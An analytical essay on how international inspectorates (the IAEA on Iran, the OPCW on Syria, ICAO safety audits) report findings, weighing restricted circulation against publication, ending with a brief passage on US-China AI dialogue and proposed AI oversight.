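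By 2026 Iran's main objection concerned the cause of the disruption to inspections. Najafi told the Board that the attacks and the threat of more had made access to the damaged sites impossible. In November foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that the IAEA acknowledged the disruption but would not name "military aggression" as its principal cause, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Iran's mission in Vienna had already called the IAEA's reporting "semi-technical, and politically influenced", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

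In the June report, Grossi named both attackers, dated the strikes and accepted that they had created "an unprecedented situation". He also quoted Iran's argument that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". He replied that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. That answers the legal argument but not the practical one, which the facts in the report only partly support. War explains much of the gap in the spring of 2026, when the IAEA itself stopped work. It does not explain why Iran sent no information about the ten undamaged facilities outside Bushehr, since Iran could have done so by letter.

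Because the SIR is restricted, the public also can't check the figures that Najafi quoted from it. He said that, according to the SIR for 2024, Iran accounted for more than 72% of the IAEA's verification activities in states with a comprehensive agreement and no additional protocol, and was "draining more than 56% of the Agency's annual verification budget". The second figure looks wrong as he described it, because in 2019 Iran accounted for about 15% of the safeguards spending that the Secretariat could assign to particular states. The 56% is probably Iran's share of spending on the same small group of states as the 72%. Governments can check this in the SIR's cost tables.

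### Monthly reports on Syria

The OPCW's reports on Syria reach the public without a vote. In September 2013, after the sarin attack near Damascus, the Executive Council ordered the Secretariat to report every month on the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council required that it receive the same report through the UN Secretary-General. He attaches a covering letter, and the UN issues both as a document for general distribution. *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024) forwarded the 129th report three days after its reporting period ended.

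Governments on the Executive Council had the Secretariat add the findings of the Fact-Finding Mission, which investigates whether chemical weapons were used, and later the Secretariat's follow-up on Syria's declaration. The 129th report therefore covers destruction, alleged use and the declaration. The OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, and other countries had destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. The Secretariat still judged that the declaration "cannot be considered accurate and complete".

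The report openly discloses questions that went unanswered. In July 2021, Syria told the OPCW that an attack had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the 2018 Douma incident at a site 60 km from where inspectors had last seen them. The Secretariat asked at once who had moved them and why. Three years later, it was still reporting that Syria had not replied.

### The Declaration Assessment Team

A separate group, the Declaration Assessment Team, works on the gaps in Syria's declaration. It questions officials, visits sites and takes samples. Its detailed reports go to the Council as "highly protected" documents, the OPCW's usual classification for samples and their analysis.

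In 2019 the Secretariat issued its findings on Syria in two versions for two audiences. The team met Syrian officials in The Hague in March and went to Syria from 10 to 17 April, where it held one interview, visited five sites and collected 33 samples. Its report, EC-91/HP/DG.2, is dated 1 July. Four days later the Secretariat issued an unclassified summary, EC-91/DG.23, and the Council met on 9 July. The Director-General cited both documents and gave the counts of visits and samples in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Ninety-First Session* (2019).

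A reader without clearance could thus learn that a classified report existed, when the Secretariat wrote it, how much fieldwork it drew on and where to find the open version. The classified and open versions on Syria reached governments and the public in the same week, before the Council's debate. This is better than the arrangement for the Verification Implementation Report (VIR), the OPCW's restricted yearly report, whose public summary for 2018 came out about two months after the VIR was due.

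The practice may not have lasted. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) records that the Council noted the team's report of 2 July 2025, also highly protected, but that entry mentions no summary. The public monthly reports fill part of the gap. The 129th reported that the team had visited three declared sites in May 2024, taken eight samples and interviewed three people. It also reported that samples from two declared sites had contained "unexpected chemicals", which the Secretariat did not identify. The Secretariat had shared the results with Syria in February 2021 and October 2023, asked again on 11 June 2024 for a scientifically plausible explanation, and received an answer on the last day of the deadline.

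Without the names of the chemicals, outside chemists can't judge whether Syria's explanations were implausible or the Secretariat was being stubborn. The Secretariat disclosed enough about another sample for an expert to see why the inspectors kept asking. It said that a chemical found at the Barzah research centre in late 2018 belonged to category 2.B.04 of the convention's schedules, and in 2019 the Director-General had said that one such find could be a breakdown product of a Schedule 1 chemical.

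### What outsiders can check about the inspectors

The Secretariats write these reports about a state, but readers can also use them to learn about the inspectors' work. The IAEA's old timeliness rule, which it stopped reporting on, required monthly checks of highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor. By that standard, the IAEA had missed at least eleven checks in a row on Iran's 440.9 kg by June 2026. Grossi wrote that verification was "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". No public document allows the same calculation for another country.

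A footnote in the June report also shows that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, about 98%, before the war and had estimated the rest. So in 2026 the IAEA was unsure where the material had gone, but had little doubt about how much there had been.

The enrichment plant at Isfahan reflects less well on the IAEA. Iran declared the plant in June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. A year later the IAEA still did not know the plant's precise location. Iran is mostly to blame, since it refuses to apply the rule that a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. But the IAEA had also failed to locate the plant with satellite images, though it had used them to spot vehicles at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

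On other points the reports leave out the most important figures. Grossi listed each request for access and each reply for January and February 2026, but for the months after the attacks of 28 February he wrote only that the IAEA had "interacted" with Iran on the subject, taking account of the circumstances. Readers can't tell how many inspections the IAEA requested, how many Iran refused, or how many the IAEA decided not to attempt, so they can't judge how far any lack of inspections was due to Iran rather than to the IAEA's own decisions.

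The IAEA's September 2025 report on the nuclear deal put the yearly cost of verifying Iran's commitments under the deal and Iran's additional protocol at €10.4 million, with €4.6 million of that from voluntary contributions. Iran had stopped applying both in February 2021. There may be good reasons to keep paying for staff and equipment, but outsiders can ask what those reasons are only because the Secretariat published the figure.

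Syria offers a rarer chance to compare old reports with what inspectors found after a hostile government had gone. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors let the OPCW in. In a March 2026 briefing, transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), the senior UN disarmament official Adedeji Ebo said the OPCW had information on more than 100 further sites that might have played a part in the weapons programme. Since March 2025 it had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and collected over 6,000 documents. At least two of those locations could turn out to be sites that Syria should have declared.

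The Secretariat's warnings about the declaration, which it repeated for years while Syria denied them, therefore look justified. The "more than 100" are leads rather than confirmed hidden plants, and the hit rate so far, two in 20, suggests that many will turn up nothing. However, the Secretariat doubted the declaration but could not find what was missing from it. A reader in 2024 who saw "all 27 declared facilities destroyed" but skipped the caveat ten paragraphs later would have badly misjudged how much the inspectors knew.

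By contrast, Russia's delegate at the same meeting complained that the Secretariat was looking for things to blame on the former government. He also criticized a new 84-page report that blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack in 2016, saying the investigators had broken the chain of custody for a cylinder and relied on unidentified experts. Whether or not he was right, he could dispute particular steps because the OPCW had published its reasoning at length. But outsiders learned of a disagreement within the OPCW over Douma only when an internal document leaked in 2019, because the Secretariat had published the team's conclusion without the dissenting view. The Director-General dismissed the document as the kind of subjective view that individuals in a team may express.

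The transcript also records a failure that the OPCW could easily have left vague. In January 2026 a team went to a location near Aleppo to examine containers for chemical ingredients and 75 undeclared cylinders. They found the containers but not the cylinders, which the Syrian authorities found had reportedly been destroyed at a local scrapyard. The next day, inspectors saw pieces there that may have come from the cylinders. Ebo did not say when the Secretariat first heard about the cylinders, so outsiders cannot judge whether the inspectors were slow to get there.

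## Aviation safety audits: from confidential findings to published scores

Reports on Iran and Syria became public because other governments suspected them. In civil aviation, by contrast, nearly every country has an audit result published with its government's agreement.

The auditors work for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal that sets safety standards for its 193 member states. They examine the national authority that licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and is supposed to catch unsafe operators, not the airlines themselves. They judge each authority on eight "critical elements", which include aviation law, trained staff, surveillance of airlines and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO launched the audits in January 1999 as the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme.

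### How more people came to see the results

ICAO's earlier safety assessments were voluntary and strictly confidential. *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight* (Blumenkron, 2009), a McGill University master's thesis, traces the change that followed through the papers of ICAO's Assembly, where all members sit, and its smaller Council. Forty-one states, most of them European, asked for more disclosure, while fifty-three African states told the Assembly that the findings were meant to be confidential. In 1998 the Assembly made audits compulsory and decided on "greater transparency and increased disclosure", without defining how much.

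| Date | What ICAO disclosed or agreed to disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Analysis of findings for each region and the world | Governments |
| 2002 | A summary of each state's audit | Governments |
| 2004 | The full final reports | Governments |
| March 2006 | Results of each state that consents, by 23 March 2008 | The public |
| March 2008 | The names of six states that had not consented | The public |
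| January 2014 (planned) | Unresolved "significant safety concerns" | The public |
| By May 2016 | Scores from 0 to 100% in each audit area | The public |

The last two dates come from the Polish Civil Aviation Authority's *200th Session of the ICAO Council Takes Place in Montreal*, which mentions the plan, and from a 2016 copy of ICAO's *Safety Audit* page.

Governments had a legal reason to want the full reports. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, a state must accept another state's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, which is hard to judge from a summary. By July 2004, follow-up visits had also shown that 36 states were not making proper progress on their own plans to fix problems. France's representative on the Council proposed publishing audit reports in full, and that autumn the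 Assembly ordered ICAO to give them to all member states.

Crashes helped bring about the next step. The opening speaker at a conference of national aviation chiefs in March 2006 noted that six major accidents in August and September 2005 had killed more people than all the accidents of 2004, according to ICAO's report of the meeting. African states still wanted the audit reports to go only to governments, according to Blumenkron, and Latin American states worried about misuse. The conference agreed on public release with each state's consent. About 70 states consented before it ended, according to the news release *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006), in which ICAO also promised to publish a list of any states that missed the deadline.

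As promised, on 28 March 2008 ICAO named Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe as states that had not consented to the release of their audit results. On 16 July it announced that every state it had audited had now consented. Naming the holdouts probably worked, but by then consenting was easy, because a state could choose to release only a one-page chart.

Many states chose to release only the chart of their audit results, which rates a state from 1 to 10 on each critical element and shows the world average for comparison. In mid-2008, AeroSafety World (2008), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, found results from the round of audits then under way online for 28 of ICAO's 190 members. Fourteen had posted a final report, on average 152 pages long, and the other fourteen had posted only the chart. Another 47 had agreed to release the chart alone.

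At least 18 states that had released a full summary report in the first round released only the chart in the second, including Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The group also included France, whose representative had argued for full publication four years earlier, and the Netherlands, which had asked ICAO, after a runway accident in 2003, to look into making audit results public. Indonesia, Jordan and Sudan, which had released nothing in the first round, posted their reports in the second. The states did not explain their choices on ICAO's site.

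The final reports are more useful than the chart for judging the auditors. Even in the form ICAO abridges for the public, they show which findings a state accepted or rejected and how the auditors reasoned, whereas the chart gives only the result. Blumenkron nevertheless thought the programme had reached full transparency, since the governments that could act on the complete reports had them. She accepted that ICAO could go further by making publication of the complete reports compulsory.

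### How the score works

The public figure today is a percentage called effective implementation. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, explains the method. Auditors work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in those years. If a state can't produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors record a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". They leave out questions that don't apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. The score is then:

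Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 700 of the 790 questions apply to a country. Of these, 400 are about whether it has the right laws, staff and procedures, and 300 are about whether it uses them. The country satisfies 365 of the first kind and 90 of the second, so its score is 455 ÷ 700 = 65%. Another country satisfies 245 of the first kind and 210 of the second, and also scores 65%, although its inspectors do far more of the actual work.

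Now suppose the first country writes the 35 laws and procedures it lacks. Its score rises to 490 ÷ 700 = 70%, which is above the world average for 2024, yet it still fails 70% of the questions about practice.

Older results reported the percentage not effectively implemented. ICAO's auditors visited Indonesia from 6 to 15 February 2007 and put its "lack of effective implementation" at 45.05%, against an average of 40.31% for the 66 states in the comparison. Effective implementation was therefore about 55% in Indonesia and 60% on average.

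### Rules on paper and rules in practice

The invented example shows the score's main weakness, and ICAO's own averages suggest that this weakness matters. ICAO calls the first five critical elements "establishment", meaning what a state has to set up, and the last three "implementation", meaning what it does with them. For the 159 states ICAO compared between 2014 and 2024, the average score rose by 9.6 percentage points on establishment and about 3.7 on implementation. The smallest gain, two points, was in resolving safety problems, which already had one of the lowest scores.

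Part of this gap may come from the way ICAO records progress. Its experts in Montreal can close a finding by reading the documents a state sends, but only for questions that need no visit, which are mostly about laws and procedures. ICAO generally can't credit improvements in practice until a team visits, so a country's score can understate its actual performance as well as overstate it.

ICAO has partly addressed the mixing of rules on paper with actual practice in its audit scores. After a review by a group of experts, it added a separate score for the three implementation elements and another for questions with a large effect on operational safety. Governments can see both on a restricted website. The 2016 public page divided scores by subject, such as aircraft operations or airports, and each subject mixes questions about rules with questions about practice. An inspector with no legal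 power to ground an aircraft is not much use, which justifies including questions about rules, but not giving each one the same weight as a question about whether inspections take place.

The same group found that some questions had nothing to do with safety oversight, according to ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*. Including them means the score partly measures something else. ICAO also acknowledges in its indicator catalogue entry *1.001 Effective implementation (EI)* that the questions test only a sample of its standards.

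India's case is harder to call a flaw in the scoring. The state-owned Airports Authority of India provided air traffic control and also regulated its own controllers. The head of the aviation regulator said that India would have scored 71.13% if ICAO had not counted this against it, Business Standard reported. But it is fair to mark a country down for self-regulation, and the government decided to hand regulation of the controllers to the aviation regulator.

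### Red flags

ICAO reports some urgent findings without waiting for the next score. A significant safety concern arises when a state lets an airline or another operator keep an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates "an immediate safety risk to international civil aviation". Under a procedure the Council approved in November 2006, ICAO notifies the state within 15 days of the end of the visit and sets a deadline for correcting the problem. If the state misses the deadline, ICAO informs all other governments. In April 2008 six states had unresolved concerns, but the public could not find out which states they were.

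Later ICAO put a red flag beside such countries on its public results page, *Safety Audit Results*. When it flagged Thailand, twelve other states, including Georgia, Nepal and Uruguay, already had flags, according to GantNews. Thai Airways responded that it operated to the highest safety standards. This claim did not contradict ICAO, which says on the page that a flag "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in an airline or airport, because it concerns the regulator. Passengers may find this hard to reconcile with the phrase "immediate safety risk".

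From April 2016 the consulting arm of Britain's aviation authority worked with the Thai regulator to get ICAO to lift its published flag on Thailand's safety oversight. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that ICAO eventually did so. The consultants welcomed the decision, noting that almost 800,000 passengers had flown from the UK to Thailand the year before. The flag gave Thailand a strong commercial reason to fix its oversight, although the deficiency would have worried other governments even without a published flag.

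### Refusals, scores and accidents

Publication does not seem to have driven states away from the audits. By the start of 2025 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, and those 187 oversee 99% of international air traffic. The six exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. ICAO does not describe any of them as having refused, and conflict or a very small aviation sector would explain most of the missing audits. Afghanistan and Iraq had audits based on documents alone. Between 2022 and 2024 states asked for ten postponements, while ICAO carried out almost 100 activities.

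ICAO can also record a finding, or even a significant safety concern, if a government does not answer a mandatory request for information.

Blumenkron credited a large improvement to a related measure, a procedure the Council approved in 2005 for reporting a persistently non-compliant state to all the others. The list of states that had missed an audit or a follow-up visit, or had sent no plan to correct their problems, fell from 26 in March 2006 to nine in July 2008. The threat of being reported may have helped, but most of the states that left the list did so because auditors visited them during ICAO's new audit round, which required a visit to every state.

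The average score for the 159 states rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. Among states with at least two audits in that period, 50 improved, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 got worse, by an average of 15.3. ICAO took this as a sign of the programme's positive effect, which is a generous reading. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 50 of 89 would rise about one time in seven. The gains were larger than the losses, though, which somewhat supports ICAO's reading.

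Changes as large as 15 or 20 points also raise a question about the measurement. Some regulators surely did improve or decline that much, but others may have met a stricter team or a new edition of the questions. Readers cannot tell from the score which of these causes applies, or how often two teams visiting the same country would agree. The score grades the state, whereas the IAEA's old goal-attainment figures graded the inspectors' work.

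ICAO has claimed a link between its audits and fewer accidents but has not shown one. Its report plots fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 against a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 to each year's traffic. The projection therefore assumes that without the audits the rate would never have fallen below that level. Better aircraft alone make that unlikely, and ICAO lists technology among the other causes of the improvement. A more convincing test would compare countries whose scores rose with similar countries whose scores did not, allowing for traffic and wealth.

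There is better evidence that governments act on the results. On 7 April 2008 the United Kingdom asked the European Union to ban all airlines certified by Gabon, because ICAO's audit had cast doubt on Gabon's ability to oversee them. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 715/2008* (2008) records that Gabon's authorities "reacted promptly" when the European Commission consulted them. Some states had feared this kind of pressure, and in 1998 the Assembly had urged states to use the results only for safety. A ban on safety grounds is consistent with that, but a government could also use a poor audit as a pretext for protecting its own airlines.

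### Why arms inspectors face a harder problem

An aviation audit depends on the state's cooperation, and the state usually has reasons to give it, since a poor regulator endangers its own citizens and an audit can bring technical help. Auditors look for weaknesses that the government may not know about or can't afford to fix, not for concealed activity. ICAO can therefore publish its planned audits months ahead, though similar notice would ruin many arms inspections. A ministry can tidy its files before the auditors arrive, but it can't train a corps of inspectors in a few weeks.

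The burden of proof also differs between ICAO and the IAEA. An ICAO auditor who lacks evidence of compliance marks the question unsatisfactory. When the IAEA lacks access, it may draw no conclusion. Because its findings can lead to sanctions, it has to be careful about treating missing evidence as proof of a violation.

The reaction to a bad result is also less centralised. Each government can restrict unsafe foreign airlines in its own airspace, airlines can lose routes, and passengers can book elsewhere. Governments and passengers need information to act. A finding about a hidden weapons programme goes mainly to the IAEA Board and the Security Council, and an ordinary traveller could do little with it.

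ICAO also audits aviation security, meaning protection against hijacking and sabotage, but it keeps the details of those audits confidential because it thinks published gaps could help "bad actors". Under ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, the information released includes an indication of how far a state has implemented the critical elements of security oversight. This compromise is meant to alert other governments while keeping sensitive information from the public.

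## What restricted circulation protects and what it costs: the cases compared

The IAEA and the OPCW have different disclosure rules for different reports, as does ICAO, which discloses more of its safety audits than of its security audits.

| Report | Who reads it in full | What the public gets | Are states named? | What it measures | Who outside the secretariat checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
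| IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) | Member states | The two opening parts, under a quarter of the pages | In groups; few for specific problems | Conclusions on states, and inspectors' effort; no longer inspectors' results | The Board, which takes note of it |
| IAEA reports on Iran | Member states and the Security Council | The whole text, about a week later | Yes | What inspectors could and could not verify | The Board, in debate; Iran, in published replies |
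| OPCW Verification Implementation Report (VIR) | Member states | A separate summary for 2018; the general annual report | Rarely | Effort, and aims that inspectors met every time in 2018 | The Executive Council, which notes it |
| OPCW monthly reports on Syria | The Executive Council and the Security Council | The whole text | Yes | Findings and unanswered questions | Both councils, in debate |
| ICAO safety audits | Member governments | Scores, and an abridged report if the state agrees | Yes | The state's results, not the auditors' | The audited state, which can reject findings |

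A published report may not be frank about the inspectors' own work. The restricted Safeguards Implementation Report for 2000 graded that work, whereas the public June 2026 report on Iran left out how many visits the IAEA had requested that spring. Restricted circulation may have made it easier for the IAEA to be frank in the earlier report.

### The case for restriction

Defenders of restriction argue that states open their plants partly because the IAEA has promised, in paragraph 5 of the model agreement, not to publish what it learns there. If that promise looked weak, operators would show inspectors less, and governments that had not accepted the additional protocol would have another reason not to. Defenders also fear that publishing a weakness would show a cheating state where to hide violations. They add that staff can often settle a late report with a phone call, but once the state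 is named in print, its ministers have to defend the lapse and its rivals can exploit it.

The same concern is stronger for secret intelligence, which governments sometimes give the IAEA on condition that it does not pass it to other members. Trevor Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, argues for much more openness but accepts this limit. Disclosure could reveal a technical capability or endanger a human source.

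*International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (2015), an investigation by McIntosh and Burr for the National Security Archive in Washington, cites people with experience of the IAEA who gave more mundane reasons for the agency's secrecy. They said staff tend to err on the side of caution, lack the time to review documents, and worry that outsiders will misunderstand technical work. In 2014 the IAEA closed its safeguards symposium to the press and public so that participants would not feel "inhibited".

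### The case for openness

Critics reply that the governments entitled to read the full report do little with it. Hibbs (2013) wrote in *Safeguards in the Spotlight* that the Board routinely takes note of the SIR, after which the report is "tucked away for posterity". Governments also differ in how much information of their own they have. Findlay (2012) reports in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* that ten countries supplied information for the IAEA's November 2011 report on possible weapons work in Iran. A government with satellites and an intelligence service can compare the Secretariat's conclusions with its own, but a small delegation with no technical adviser can't.

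The critics add that the reports leak anyway, and that leaks spread figures without the explanation that should accompany them. They also doubt that the public will trust a verdict without seeing the evidence. American officials made this last point after India's nuclear test of May 1974, which shook confidence in safeguards even though the reactor involved was not under them. According to McIntosh and Burr, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote that detailed data on inspectors' work at specific facilities could "contribute to a sense of assurance".

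### Cooperation after leaks and publication

At least seven editions of the SIR have leaked. Findlay lists those for 2008, 2012, 2013 and 2014. The blog Arms Control Law has posted the next three known to have leaked, starting with the report for 2017. Joyner (2018), in *2017 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, said that report came from a source in Vienna who wanted more transparency.

Leaks do not appear to have caused a general retreat from the additional protocol. Any effect should appear there, because states are free to refuse it. The number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol rose from 118 in 2014 to 131 in 2019 and 138 in 2025. This is a weak test, because the leaked reports named few states over specific problems and nobody can know how many more states would have joined without the leaks.

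In 2008 the press learned the results of samples that inspectors had taken at Dair Alzour, the site of a building that Israel had bombed. Syria complained that the leak showed some parties were trying to use the IAEA's work for "political purposes". But it also would not show inspectors the debris from the building, and it put off a second visit that the IAEA had requested in July, three months before the IAEA sent it the sample results.

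Publication looks like a minor factor in Iran's suspension of cooperation with the IAEA. The Board had been releasing reports on Iran for years, and the suspension came after Iran's facilities were bombed. ICAO publishes audit scores and has still audited nearly all its members. No public source measures how candid officials are with inspectors during a visit, which is where a loss of trust would probably appear first.

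### What a cheat could learn

No leaked or published report is known to have helped a state hide something. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because a state that cheated successfully would not reveal how. A stronger reason to doubt that publishing yearly totals is dangerous is that the likely cheat is usually the government itself, which already knows how often inspectors visited its plants and what they reported about them.

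McIntosh and Burr published a 1976 American embassy cable from the US National Archives that contains the IAEA's interim report on a 1975 inspection in Taiwan. Technical problems with the cameras at a research reactor had forced the IAEA to replace them with closed-circuit television and to make extensive measurements of the spent fuel. Taiwan's operators could see the new equipment, and the US government read about the failure, but the safeguards records in Vienna remained closed to historians.

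The open literature describes general weaknesses in IAEA safeguards. The IAEA plans inspections on the assumption that a bomb needs about 8 kg of plutonium, whereas the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg is enough. Critics whom Findlay cites have also argued, with examples from Japan, France and the United Kingdom, that the IAEA can't give timely warning of a diversion at plants that handle material in bulk. A cheat would therefore have learned very little from the SIR's 2010 figure of 74% for conversion and fuel plants.

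The danger is greater with evidence from an open investigation. When the IAEA told Syria in October 2008 that the samples contained processed uranium, Syria answered that the particles came from Israeli bombs. Syria was entitled to see the evidence against it, but a state that learns exactly what a laboratory has found can also fit its explanation to the finding. This is a reason to keep findings secret while samples are under investigation, but not to withhold the number of inspections that fell short the year before.

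### Whether naming states brings correction

The best evidence that naming states improves their compliance comes from the IAEA's report for 2012, which named eight states with especially poor records of sending declarations under their additional protocols. Five of them cleared their backlogs in 2013: Mexico sent 17 declarations, Greece 16, Ireland 15, and Portugal and Uruguay 14 each. Findlay wrote that naming and shaming appeared to have worked.

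The case is weaker than it looks because other governments could read the names before the leak, so nobody can separate the effect of publicity from the effect of embarrassment among diplomats. The named states also did not all improve. The share of Brazil's accounting reports that were late rose from 18% in 2012 to 42% in 2013, and Thailand's rose from 81% to 87%, although the measure of lateness may have differed between the two years. The number of states that had never sent even an initial declaration rose from 16 to 19, perhaps partly because more protocols had come into force.

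Publicly naming a country seems to work best when its government is capable and has little to correct. In the public part of its report for 2013, the IAEA disclosed that Uzbekistan had failed to declare small amounts of nuclear material and some small-scale activities. A year later it reported that Uzbekistan had satisfactorily addressed most of the issues. But the IAEA was already working with the government, so publicity may have added little. By contrast, Assad's Syria never fully declared its chemical weapons despite more than a decade of public reports.

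### Leaks without context

Opponents of naming states have good evidence that lapses can be used for political attacks. After reporters obtained the SIR for 2012, Hibbs collected messages about it that spread on Twitter. One contrasted 1,356 days of IAEA work in Iran with 180 in France. Another concluded, "This is bias. Statistics don't lie," after comparing Iran's share of inspections with the number of late-reporting states.

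Neither comparison means much, because the IAEA checks only selected facilities in France, a nuclear-weapon state, and nearly all the frequently late states were developing countries with little nuclear activity. Hibbs attributed their lateness to poor understanding, low priority or lack of resources, and he regretted telling Reuters that "states are always trying to see what they can get away with".

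In 2013 the public had only extracts, because the full text was not online, so the episode is clearer evidence against partial leaks than against publication. Governments that have the whole report can also be misled. The SIR for 2010 seemed to imply that Canada and the United Kingdom were in breach of their obligations, and both complained. According to Canadian officials, the IAEA had missed its goals in Canada because it was short of staff, though some IAEA officials told Findlay that Canada was also at fault. The complaints improved the report for all its readers, because the Secretariat afterwards gave more explanation when it reported missed goals.

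Leaks may also have made later reports less informative. The tables for 2013 gave the percentage of each state's reports that arrived late. The 2014 edition omitted that column and cut a box of figures on late declarations by half. Findlay suspected this was because the previous report had leaked. If he is right, this is the best-documented harm from disclosure in any of the cases. States kept cooperating, but the Secretariat reported less. In aviation, some states similarly went from publishing summary reports to publishing only charts.

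The reports on Iran have so far avoided this, because the Board's resolution of November 2025 lists what each one must cover. Even when an author expects a report to be published, the governing body can require a figure by asking for it specifically.

### Governments as overseers

The goal-attainment figures give some support to the complaint about weak oversight. According to Findlay, the Board congratulated the Secretariat in June 2011 on a more transparent SIR, with more detail on facilities, costs and the results of safeguards activities. That SIR covered 2010, and Heinonen found that it contained less information on inspection goals than the SIR of ten years earlier. Some of that information may have been dropped in the editions between, but the Board's praise suggests that governments noticed the new data on states more than the missing data on inspectors.

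Member states can also be very cautious in their criticism. Sweden's radiation safety regulator, SSM (2019), funded a study whose recommendations touched on the balance between independence and transparency, but added that nobody should take the funding as criticism of the IAEA's current approach.

Leaks have allowed some of the scrutiny that restricted circulation prevents. Hibbs and Goldschmidt published their analyses of the 2012 report within weeks, and a small delegation could use both for free. It is much harder to establish whether openness increases public trust. Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who worked as an intern in the safeguards department, told McIntosh and Burr that secrecy keeps the IAEA's "incredible work" from being recognised. The Twitter messages of 2013 suggest that raw figures can also damage its reputation. No study appears to have compared trust in an inspectorate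 before and after it published more.

### Findlay's proposals and the response

Findlay wants the IAEA to publish the SIR every year, with more analysis and more detail on each state's record. He thinks confidentiality deserves respect but should not be a "sacred cow". In his earlier study, Findlay suggested how the IAEA might divide the information:

- a public account of each state's general performance;
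- a confidential "management letter" telling the state how to improve;
- a classified annex for much of the detailed data.

Findlay took up a suggestion from Roger Howsley, then head of the World Institute for Nuclear Security, to use ICAO's published audits as a model. He also proposed an internal study of what should be published and what should stay restricted.

His main legal claim is that naming a state for refused access, poor accounting or a weak national authority does not "remotely" involve safeguards confidentiality. This goes too far, because paragraph 5 covers any information the IAEA obtains in applying an agreement, including a refusal that inspectors learn of by asking for access. The Board does publish such facts about Iran, so the rule has proved flexible, but a government that objected to being named would have a serious argument.

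Findlay presented a draft of the study in Vienna in July 2015, at a seminar hosted by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) and attended by IAEA staff and diplomats, among others. The center's short account, *The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), records that many people welcomed the study and mentions no objection to releasing the SIR. Laercio Vinhas, the Brazilian ambassador who then chaired the Board, suggested warning states before the report named them so that they could respond, and Findlay adopted the suggestion. Advance warning would have helped Australia, which once had to protest when the Secretariat considered recording an anomaly over material that inspectors had told Australia not to declare.

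The IAEA does not seem to have replied formally. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, said in 2015 that the Secretariat had made "numerous proposals" to the Board to release the SIR, which puts the responsibility on governments. But the Secretariat has not always pushed for release. Its 1996 plan to open most Board documents after two years, which McIntosh and Burr obtained, specifically exempted the SIR. In June 2026 the Board was still considering releasing only the usual two parts.

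The OPCW's two-part VIR for 2024 suggests that Findlay's classified annex is practical, although the public still can't read the main report.

### Iran, Russia and the non-aligned states

Several governments outside the Western group want to know more about how inspectors reach their conclusions. In September 2010 Egypt's ambassador, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, asked the Director General to expand his report on Syria. The group wanted him to assess how Israel's bombing and lack of cooperation had affected the investigation, and to explain the absence of satellite images from the six weeks after the attack. Russia also objected to the methods of an OPCW investigation, complaining about unidentified experts and the chain of custody. Iran has long disputed allegations based on intelligence, and Findlay accepts that an accused state is right to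 want to see as much of the case against it as possible.

The same governments can be much less keen on disclosure about themselves, as Syria's protest over the leaked samples shows. Western governments have also guarded their own records, and several released less of their later aviation audits than of earlier ones. Western calls for openness can also be selective. For example, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2019), where Heinonen worked, asked the IAEA for "comprehensive, transparent reports" on Iran's nuclear activities.

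Restricted circulation makes it hard for the IAEA to answer charges of bias. The agency repeatedly criticised Iran in public for refusing to provide early design information on new facilities. According to Findlay, the SIRs recorded that several other states had also failed to provide it, but didn't name them. Iran's refusal may well have been more serious, since it was a declared policy in a country with a large enrichment programme, but outsiders can't compare the cases without knowing which other states were involved.

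## What AI oversight proposals and rules say about reporting

No international body inspects AI development, and nothing the United States and China announced in the autumn of 2026 would create one. Their talks are still the closest thing to a negotiation between the two leading AI powers. Researchers outside government have drafted a treaty that includes an inspectorate.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

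The U.S. and China held their first AI dialogue in late September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Days later they agreed to continue it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in the name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two sides will use it to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the White House said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

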